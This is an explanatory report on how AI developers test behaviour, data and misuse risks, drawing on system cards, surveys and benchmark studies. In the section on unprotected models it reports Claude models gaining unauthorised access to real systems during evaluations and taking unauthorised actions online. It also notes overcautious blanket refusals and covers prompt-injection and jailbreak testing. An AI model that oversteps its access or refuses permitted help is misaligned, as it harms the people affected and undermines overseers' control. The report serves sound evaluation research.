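System cards from frontier developers include some outside tests, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the companies ran most of the evaluations themselves. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which works out to an average of roughly five internal and two external evaluations per system card.

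The external evaluations in different companies' cards came from the same small group of organisations. Some developers helped fund the organisations that tested their models. Some of the external third is therefore less independent than the label suggests, though the funding doesn't make the results wrong.

The 68% figure shows who controls most of the record, but not how companies divide their tests among behaviour, data and misuse, because the mapping sorts evaluations by who ran them and who paid for them. If a company tends to publish one kind of result and withhold another, outside tests in its system cards will correct only a small part of the imbalance.

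Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about frontier models rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They argue that auditors need secure access to companies' private records, including those showing how staff make safety decisions.

They also define data risk more broadly than the seven impacts above. Their proposed audits would cover information security, including protection against the theft of user data or the model itself. An auditor would check this by looking at who has access to a company's computers rather than by questioning the model. A company could do a great deal of security work that barely appears in the results section of a system card.

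The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, assessed leading developers more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The December edition concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency. This supports the view that the published record is thin. It does little to show whether companies test model behaviour more than data and misuse risks, because poor oversight could affect tests of all three.

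### Chinese developers publish very few results

SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, looked for safety results from nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026:

- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model.
- 9 of those 31 had a result available at or before launch.
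- 813 releases had no safety disclosure that the firm could find.

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with a general safety statement but no specific result, since SemiAnalysis did not accept general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

The firm required only one result, which could be on harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The count therefore mixes all three risks, and a company that tested only for offensive language would look the same as one that tested only for help with cyber attacks.

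The 3.6% figure also gives every model equal weight, regardless of its importance. Nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, so many were probably minor versions that few people use. A company that published full results for its flagship model and nothing for 20 smaller versions would have a disclosure rate below 5%. Weighting models by number of users could give a very different figure.

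The Indian Express notes that Chinese companies may also have run private tests. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an external testing programme run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Chinese companies can register their models for assessment, and the institute then issues certificates and publishes results. Results for a model already on sale would come too late for its launch report.

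SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, but Reuel and colleagues scored release reports from both countries:

| Country | Sensitive content | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| China | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

American developers published more about every impact in the table, and developers in both countries published least about privacy. These scores are about a year older than the SemiAnalysis count and cover universities and state laboratories as well. Even so, the gap between the countries is wide enough that a large number of minor releases probably doesn't fully explain China's low disclosure rate.

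### What companies study in research papers

Research papers give a different view of a company's interests because each one usually represents months of work by named staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It excludes system cards, so the results don't simply repeat the evidence from release reports.

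They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, including 383 with authors from the companies. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so for most of the analysis they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and evaluation and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Google and OpenAI still included bias results in their release reports in the same years, but a company can run a standard bias benchmark before every launch without assigning anyone to study bias.

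Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched any of them.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of company papers | University papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
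| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The shares are calculated from 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, after the adjustment for authorship.

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and accuracy made up roughly a third of all the companies' papers on high-risk subjects. This complicates the conclusion of Strauss and colleagues, who treat the low totals as evidence that companies neglect the harms of products in real use. The test code from open-source projects had a similar focus, with developers mostly checking whether software gave correct results. Customers notice wrong answers quickly, which gives companies an obvious reason to study them.

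The search missed any paper that didn't use the words on its lists, and none of those lists covered cyber attacks or biological weapons. Phishing and disinformation are forms of misuse, but they share a row with ordinary misinformation, which a model can produce without a malicious user. The low figure in that row therefore can't show that companies neglect research on misuse.

Two separate measures suggest that the neglect of data is not uniform and that Google publishes more on data risks than its main competitors. Strauss and colleagues found a visible body of work on privacy and security at Google DeepMind, which they attribute to Google's interest in selling secure cloud services. Google also had the highest privacy score in the company table above.

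As with release reports, companies decide which papers to publish. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have held research back for competitive reasons. Fewer papers on a subject could therefore mean less research, more secrecy or both.

### Published tests for severe misuse

Frontier developers differ most from downstream developers in their dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help someone do severe harm. A bank has little reason to check whether its assistant could explain how to make a nerve agent, but the company that trained the underlying model has much more, because thousands of other businesses and millions of people may use the same model.

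A full evaluation tests what the model can do without its safeguards, since an attacker may find a way round them, and whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests, including jailbreaks. A model might pass the refusal test only because it knows too little chemistry to be useful. A later model with more knowledge could be dangerous even with the same safeguards.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked which of these tests companies had reported for models from 2024 and early 2025. In the table below, "reported" means they found a description of the test from the company, even if it gave few details. "Claimed" means the company stated only a conclusion.

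| Model | Test without safeguards | Test with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 | Reported | Not reported |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | Not reported | Reported, basic tests only |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | Claimed, type of test unclear | Claimed, type of test unclear |
| DeepSeek R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

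All of these models are now old, and the companies may have changed their practices since, but the table still shows how uneven misuse testing looked from the outside. Meta's entry rests on a single sentence, which says the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Meta may have done extensive tests to reach that conclusion, but the sentence would count as at least one claimed test and no published results.

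Bowen and colleagues also ran their own small test. They used public chemistry questions to measure relevant knowledge, then rewrote them as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Outsiders can therefore run part of a misuse evaluation on a finished product. However, Bowen and colleagues could not test these models with the safeguards removed, because the companies had not given them access to such versions.

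Chinese developers had published less. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (the last is the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system). Some may have published tests for one or two of the three.

Strauss and colleagues go further and argue that AI companies' risk disclosures focus almost exclusively on malicious use. They support this with a few examples rather than a count. One is a 2025 Anthropic report on people who had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. That report came from monitoring real customers, so it is evidence that Anthropic looks for misuse, but not that it tests its models for misuse risks.

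### Does misuse rank higher than behaviour or data?

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to report misuse tests more fully than privacy tests. Anthropic reported what Claude 3.5 could do with fewer refusals, which is a demanding kind of misuse test, but nine of its release reports contained just one vague reference to a privacy evaluation. OpenAI reported both kinds of dangerous-capability test for o1, but its average privacy score was below 0.5. Google's record is more mixed, and Meta and DeepSeek published so little about dangerous capabilities that the same claim would be hard to defend for them.

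The evidence is stronger for chemical and biological misuse than for cyber attacks or everyday crime. The bank would care most about fraud, and it would learn almost nothing about that from a company's reassuring result on nerve agents. Downstream and frontier developers can both say they test for misuse but mean quite different things.

It is much harder to say whether frontier developers test for misuse more than for behaviour. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations between companies and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing organisation, because these focused on subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. Bowen and colleagues did not examine tests for bias or ordinary errors. Neither study scores biological-weapons tests and bias tests on the same scale.

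Counting the tests in system cards would help only with a strict rule about what counts as one test. Suppose a card reports a bias benchmark with 10,000 questions, a month-long trial in which biologists work with the model, and five short chemistry quizzes. Counting each named test gives six misuse tests and one behaviour test, while counting questions puts behaviour far ahead. The trial with biologists might outweigh everything else in staff time, but outsiders could know this only if companies published their staff hours.

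## Are behaviour risks tested more because they are easier to test?

Ease of testing probably explains part of the gap that Gao and colleagues found, but some data and misuse risks are also easy to test. The bank can ask its assistant about overdraft fees at any time and compare the answers with its own price list, but it can't search the data that another company used to train the underlying model. However, searching its own support conversations for account numbers or asking its assistant to write a scam message doesn't take much more effort than asking about fees.

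### What a test needs

To run a test, a developer needs access to what the test examines, a rule for judging the result, and enough resources. Here is how five possible tests compare.

| Test | Access | Rule for judging the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: wrong answers about fees | The bank's own assistant | The answer matches the price list or it doesn't | Writing questions and checking the scores |
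| Data: personal details in the support conversations | The bank's own files | A real name or number is there or it isn't | Staff time to read a sample |
| Data: one document in the model developer's training set | Usually only the model developer has the data | A statistical estimate | Specialist skills and computing power |
| Misuse: fraud advice | The bank's own assistant | The reply would help a fraudster or it wouldn't | Inventing varied, disguised requests |
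| Misuse: help with a biological weapon | The underlying model, ideally without its safeguards | The help would work in practice or it wouldn't | Experts, laboratories and secure computers |

The two data tests differ more from each other than either does from the behaviour test, and so do the two misuse tests.

### Access to training data and unprotected models

Model developers usually describe their training data only in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card for Claude 4, which lists public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. A bank could not tell from that list whether a particular customer's complaint was in the training set.

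Some outside testers are gaining access that a bank buying access to Claude does not get. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It chose this approach because some information, including details about training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

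Lack of access could therefore explain why survey respondents rated the content of pre-training data as very important but gave data tests lower priority. It can't explain neglect of fine-tuning data, which respondents rated as even more important and usually have on their own computers.

Anyone who can use a product can run simple misuse tests by sending it harmful requests. Testing what a model can do without its safeguards is harder and can cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet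 access.

Anthropic later temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access and began monitoring some of the others live, according to Caroline Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Testing how a chatbot answers questions about overdraft fees doesn't require these precautions.

### How to judge a reply

A misuse test is easy to score if it only has to establish whether a model refused. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of how to build safety into a model during training, scored replies on six public benchmarks of harmful requests by giving an AI judge one short instruction, a method the bank could copy in an afternoon. The judge answered "yes" if the reply gave harmful, usable help and "no" if it refused, redirected the user or stayed too vague.

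AI judges also seem to agree with people about misuse at least as often as about everyday safety. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's judgements with those of human annotators on 100 responses and found 97% agreement. *DailySafe* (2026), which tests safety in everyday conversations, found that its AI judge matched manual safety judgements in 269 of 300 cases (89.7%). These figures give no reason to think that misuse is harder to judge, although they don't prove that it is easier, since the tasks were different.

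Testing becomes difficult when the tester wants to know whether a harmful reply would work. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* points out that checking the accuracy of bomb-making instructions takes expert knowledge. A model that confidently answers with nonsense fails a refusal test even though its answer would help nobody. The bank has less trouble with this because its fraud team can recognise a convincing scam message.

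The AI judge may also refuse to score a reply. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to score replies to dangerous requests. The judges agreed with human raters about as much as two humans agreed with each other, but one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to score 12 of the sampled replies.

Good behaviour tests can be hard to judge too. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Its definition of a safety evaluation covers both harmful requests and innocent questions that carry a risk, such as one about the dose of a drug. Both kinds test whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Like Burden and colleagues' definition, Anthropic's leaves out a search of the bank's old conversations, so the advice does little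 to help someone design a data test.

Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on refusals but fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends bringing in experts on the subject to help decide what a good answer looks like.

Tests that use single questions can also miss a problem that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes another of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

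The difficulty of testing depends heavily on the harm. A test for bad advice to a suicidal customer, which is a behaviour risk, may need more expertise than a test for advice on committing fraud, which is a misuse risk.

### Behaviour: five wrong answers in 500

Suppose the bank asks its assistant 500 questions about fees and gets five wrong answers, a failure rate of 1%. Another 500 questions might produce three wrong answers or eight, so the bank also needs a confidence interval around that estimate.

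A standard choice is the Wilson interval. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For five failures in 500, this gives a failure rate of about 0.4% to 2.3%. If customers ask 100,000 such questions a month, the bank should expect roughly 400 to 2,300 wrong answers. That range is wide, but it is enough to decide whether the assistant needs more work before launch.

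The calculation assumes that the 500 questions resemble what customers ask and that the scoring is correct. If an AI judge catches all five wrong answers but also flags 5% of the 495 correct ones, it produces about 25 false alarms. Only five of its roughly 30 flags, or 17%, are right, but an employee with the price list could check all the flagged replies in well under an hour.

### Data: was a document in the training set?

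Suppose a customer once posted a complaint containing her address on a public forum. The bank wants to know whether the complaint is in the training data of the model it bought. It can't search the data, but it could try membership inference, which uses a model's responses to estimate whether a particular document was in its training set. The method relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on.

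Take a test that catches 10% of the documents that were in the training set and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. The bank runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 100 really were in the training set:

- The test flags 10 of the 100 documents that were in the set.
- It also flags 99 of the 9,900 documents that were not.
- Only 10 of its 109 flags are right, or about 9%.

If the test flagged the customer's complaint, the chance that the complaint was in the training set would therefore rise from 1% to 9%. If the test didn't flag it, the chance would fall only to 0.9%, because the test misses 90 of the 100 documents that were in the training set.

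The same test can look excellent in a research paper, because researchers often use sets in which half the documents were in the training data. If the 10,000 documents were split this way, the test would flag 500 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 91% of its flags would be right. But the bank has no reason to expect an even split in its own documents.

The AI judge in the fee test also raised false alarms, but an employee could identify them by reading the replies. Reading the customer's complaint doesn't show whether another company trained a model on it.

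Research on large models suggests that 10% detection with 1% false alarms may be hard to achieve. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most methods did barely better than guessing. Some apparent successes came from flawed comparisons. For example, when the documents outside the training set were newer than those inside it, a method could succeed by telling old text from new.

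Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues had more success in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training additional models to show how a model responds to a document it has or hasn't seen. In practical conditions, their method still scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training the comparison models also costs far more than the bank would spend to investigate one complaint. The largest model in the study had about one billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

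Checking the bank's own support conversations requires none of this. If staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no personal details, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the conversations contain any. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%.) The arithmetic is as simple as it is for wrong answers about fees, and the evidence is as easy to check. In a collection of 200,000 conversations, however, almost 2,000 could still contain someone's details, so the bank should also run an automated search.

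### Misuse: one success in a hundred attempts

A customer who asks about a fee once has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, but a fraudster can keep trying to get a scam message. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 attempts.

Repeated attempts also increase the uncertainty. Suppose the bank sends 500 disguised fraud requests and five succeed. The interval for a single attempt's chance of success is again 0.4% to 2.3%, but the interval for the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is roughly 35% to 90%, so the bank could not tell whether a fraudster who tried 100 times would probably fail or very likely succeed.

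To be 95% confident that a fraudster has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the bank would need about 5,800 test attempts without a single success. A program can easily send that many requests, but making them varied enough is harder. Testing 5,800 versions of one trick gives the bank little evidence about tricks that nobody there has thought of.

Real attempts are not independent. A fraudster who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one who repeats a request that the assistant always refuses will never succeed. The 63% is mainly useful for showing how quickly small risks add up.

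The scoring rule can greatly change a test's result. Emmerson and colleagues rewrote dangerous requests in several ways and also placed them in simulated work settings. When they counted only a model's worst reply to each request, safety scores for the 18 models were 14 to 37 points lower than when they averaged all the replies. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. A company that allows only one attempt in a misuse test could underestimate an attacker in the same way.

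Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests how well AI systems resist instructions that attackers hide in material the systems read. The most vulnerable model had a 94.3% chance of being compromised across 15 attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. If that figure is the chance that at least one attack succeeds, and the attacks are independent and equally strong, each has only about a 17% chance of success.

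### The cost of testing for severe misuse

Researchers may have to watch people attempt dangerous laboratory work to learn whether a model would help someone do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 laboratory novices tried a series of biology tasks over the summer of 2025. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet.

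Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing the whole set. By a rough calculation, about 22% of the AI group would have had to succeed for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had doubled the success rate, the researchers would probably have missed it. The trial was still useful because it showed that access to the models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But newer models were out by the time the results were published, and a company can't repeat a trial like this before every release.

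Companies also run shorter exercises with experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. If everyone used the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours of their time, and graders then had to assess the reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have crossed its danger threshold.

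Companies therefore have good reason to use easier tests where they can. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) treated multiple-choice tests as the easiest method and red-teaming by experts as one of the harder ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

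These shares suggest that ease affects how companies test for misuse, even after they have decided to do it. But ease can't be the only influence, because all three companies could have chosen the same methods, and one relied on question sets twice as heavily as another.

The high cost of weapons tests is also largely irrelevant to the survey of downstream developers, because their misuse tests would be more like the bank's inexpensive requests for fraud advice.

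### Which ready-made tests exist?

If developers test behaviour more because the tools are better, public benchmarks should concentrate on behaviour. The largest count, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), appears to support this. It used an AI judge to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to invent facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

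The choice of benchmarks largely determined this result. Prandi and colleagues used six, including MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that supplied 59% of the questions. A wrong answer to almost any MMLU question could count as an invented fact or a sign of unreliability. The researchers included no benchmark made specifically for biological or cyber misuse, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used biological tests from SecureBio.

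Some of their labels also look doubtful. One of the six benchmarks, BBQ, supplied 30% of the questions, all of them about social bias. If the shares add up to 100%, the 7% left for everything else is too small to include all of BBQ's questions under bias, whether the average weights benchmarks or questions equally. The judge must have labelled many of them as invented facts or unreliability instead. These are all behaviour risks, so the total for behaviour doesn't change, but the finer percentages are less trustworthy.

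The balance looks quite different in collections that people built to test safety.

| Collection | Behaviour | Data | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bench-2-CoP*'s six benchmarks | Invented facts, reliability, bias | None | No dedicated benchmark |
| *HELM Safety* (2024) | Discrimination, harassment, sexual content | None | Fraud, violence, deception |
| Emmerson and colleagues' index (2026) | Loss of human control | None | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation |
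| Gray Swan's tracker (2026) | Gaming of tests, manipulative design, ideological bias | None named in press coverage | Hidden instructions, chemical and biological misuse |

As in other counts of tests, some of these entries could go in more than one column.

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined five benchmarks and ran them on 24 models. Emmerson and colleagues drew on 19 public benchmarks and built their software on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A developer who wants to test for misuse in 2026 can build on existing benchmarks and software.

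Tests for data risks are missing from every collection whose full contents are public. This was inevitable for Prandi and colleagues, because the lists they used contain 13 capabilities and nine tendencies of models, and none of these concerns what is in a dataset or who can read it. A shared benchmark would also be poorly suited to the bank, which needs to search its own conversations for account numbers. Tools for that kind of search aren't benchmarks, so a count of benchmarks understates how many data tools exist.

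An earlier review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), examined more than 200 safety evaluations and found other gaps. Few evaluations covered anything but text, some social and ethical risks had no evaluation, and most evaluations tested a model without considering where people would use it. The last gap could affect tests of both behaviour and misuse, because what counts as a correct answer or a suspicious request depends on whether a bank or a school deploys the model.

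For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and reviewed 435 tools. Many of the tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but fewer helped them discover harms or hold a company responsible. This weakens the idea that a general shortage of evaluation tools holds back testing, though the review doesn't sort the tools by whether they address behaviour, data or misuse risks.

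Tools can also be plentiful but hard to reuse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the evaluation.

### Do tools create testing, or does testing create tools?

Tools for testing misuse may be scarce because developers have little interest in such tests. Developers build tests for the problems they care about, and others can then reuse them. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that it often creates evaluations after identifying a failure in a model. If customers complain about wrong answers every day and fraud goes unnoticed for months, developers will build tools for checking answers first. Those tools would then make behaviour tests easier to run, so demand for tests and the supply of tools could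 reinforce each other.

Developers also leave many existing benchmarks unused. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but that tests of leading models had used only 12 as of March 2024. Some of the other 90 may have been poor or out of date, but with that many unused, a shortage of benchmarks is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

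Three free tools for data and misuse tests were also available well before Dai and colleagues found so few attack tests in open-source agent projects. Microsoft's Presidio finds and masks personal details in text, while Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak help developers send hostile requests to a model and score the replies. The shortage of tests may have causes other than a lack of tools. Software designed for chatbots may not suit an agent that edits files, and a small team may not know about it or have time to learn it.

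Another reason for doubt is that several of the largest frontier developers pay for expert exercises on severe misuse and publish the results, even though severe misuse is among the hardest risks to test. A company with a strong enough reason to test for a risk can apparently overcome high costs and a lack of ready-made methods.

No published study appears to compare the supply of tools for each risk with how much developers test for it. A study could follow a group of software projects before and after someone releases a free, easy misuse test for their kind of product. If misuse testing rose while behaviour testing stayed the same, that would suggest a lack of suitable tools had been limiting misuse testing. It would be simpler to repeat the survey by Gao and colleagues and ask about missing benchmarks separately for behaviour, data and misuse.

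## Do company incentives and divided responsibility explain the gap?

Company incentives probably explain part of the gap, mainly because customers notice wrong answers and complain. Developers also pass responsibility to suppliers, lawyers and users, keep quiet about training data for legal reasons, and run out of time. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which can show that a motive exists but not how much of the gap it causes.

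Five explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions about which tests developers will run.

| Explanation | Behaviour tests | Data tests | Misuse tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers notice bad output | Many, mostly for correctness | Few, until a leak becomes public | Few, unless the company itself loses money |
| Data work earns little credit | No direct effect | Few | No direct effect |
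| Developers pass responsibility on | Many, because the output is their own product | Few for a supplier's data, more for their own | Few, because they hold the user responsible |
| Findings about data create legal exposure | Little effect | Few published; the effect on private tests is unclear | Little effect |
| Deadlines cut optional tests | Most survive, because a launch depends on them | Few, unless a rule requires them | Few, unless a rule requires them |

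Besides the 16 interviews by Gao and colleagues, two sets of interviews are relevant to these predictions. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues held 45- to 90-minute interviews with ten people from commercial and non-profit organisations that train models. They say the sample is small and does not represent smaller organisations or much of the world outside Europe and North America.

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the US and EU who publish generative AI models on open-source platforms such as Hugging Face. Fourteen of them fine-tune models, so they resemble the downstream developers in the survey. The interviews were about how developers document models, so they are better evidence of what developers publish than of what they test.

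### Customers notice wrong answers

If a bank's AI assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee, a customer complains and the bank may have to refund the difference. Testing the assistant's answers about fees is therefore ordinary quality control, which a product manager would pay for even without any interest in AI safety. By contrast, an account number in the training data causes no noticeable problem until someone extracts it. If someone uses the assistant to write a scam message, it harms a stranger who may never learn that the assistant wrote it.

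One commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers conclude that developers also give low priority to disclosing information about data, such as its source, unless doing so helps sell a product or satisfies a rule.

Commercial incentives also affect which behaviour tests companies run. Another interviewee said businesses focus on toxic output because they already manage it as a reputational risk, while bias and unequal performance are less closely linked to reputation. This fits the release reports, which cover sensitive content more often than bias. The commercial developer quoted above said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

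The closest thing to a comparison within one company is a single account, without figures, from a developer at a start-up that makes small, efficient models. The developer told Tang and colleagues that the company evaluates models more extensively when customers order them, because those customers need proof that the models work in the situations they care about. For models that anyone can download, the developer relied on standard benchmarks and advised users to check the quality themselves. The developer believed that benchmarks for bias and invented facts existed but said the company was concentrating on efficiency first.

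Developers who do more than customers ask may get little in return. Two of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed had worked on teams that carefully documented their models' biases and limitations. One never received feedback on the documentation, and the other said that most readers approved of it but did not find it necessary.

However, customers do care about some data risks. A developer of banking software told Gao and colleagues that customers care particularly about privacy. A bank therefore has a commercial reason to check whether its assistant reveals account numbers, although the survey counts that check as a behaviour test. Fraud can also cost a bank money directly. If the bank has to compensate its own customers for scams, it should have the same incentive to test fraud advice as it has to test answers about overdraft fees.

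Developers also do not seem very eager to hear complaints. Collecting users' feedback about failures had the lowest average priority of any practice in the survey, 2.86 out of 4, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. If complaints were the main reason for testing, one might expect developers to collect them more actively. Gao and colleagues suggest that many developers see collecting feedback as somebody else's job. Complaints may still reach developers through support staff, and one interviewee wanted a monitoring dashboard because the team had to rely on users to report failures.

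### Data work may earn less credit

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem led to larger problems later. The researchers linked these cascades to working practices that undervalue data quality.

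At the bank, an engineer who raises the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 95% has a result to show at the next meeting. One who spends a month removing names from old conversations has less to show, because success means that no privacy incident occurs. A manager who rewards visible results will therefore tend to get more model work, even without intending to discourage data work.

Data work can also be slow in ways a manager may not see. One developer told Gao and colleagues that data labellers often disagree about the right label, and that settling these disagreements can take months.

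But the survey gives only weak support to the idea that developers neglect data because it earns little credit. Its respondents gave "ensure dataset quality" the highest average priority of any practice. They may have been describing what they thought they should do, or cleaning data may earn more credit in companies that build on existing models than it did for the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed. Cleaning may also earn credit because it improves the model, while checking the cleaned file for missed account numbers earns none, but neither study separates the two jobs.

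Low credit for data work also can't explain why misuse tests had almost exactly the same average priority as data tests, so the misuse gap must have at least one other cause. Misuse testing, such as searching for ways to make an assistant write scam messages, is work on a model, and showing colleagues how to break a product can make a lasting impression on them.

### Developers pass responsibility to others

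Engineers often take responsibility only for the parts of a system they directly control, and may ignore harm elsewhere. Widder and Nafus (2023) concluded this from interviews with engineers, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The way AI products are built encourages this division of responsibility, because developers assemble them from separate parts, such as a model from one company, a dataset from another and a cloud service from a third.

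Half of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on other companies to prevent failures in the models, datasets or services those companies supplied. One open-source developer said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Some trust in a supplier is reasonable, since the bank cannot inspect the original training data and Meta has far more staff, but Meta has never seen the bank's support conversations or its list of fees.

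*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that companies in an AI supply chain also keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. Sometimes a supplier doesn't know that it has created a risk, or the risk appears only when someone combines several suppliers' products. A model that follows instructions closely and a tool that replaces lost cards may each work well alone, but together they could let a fraudster have a replacement card sent to a new address.

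Inside a company, developers can hand difficult questions to lawyers and compliance staff. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees, a developer who worked with sensitive customer data, described asking the legal or compliance team and said, "if they say no, I just stop". This isn't necessarily neglect, because the developer was not an expert in data privacy and worked with that team constantly.

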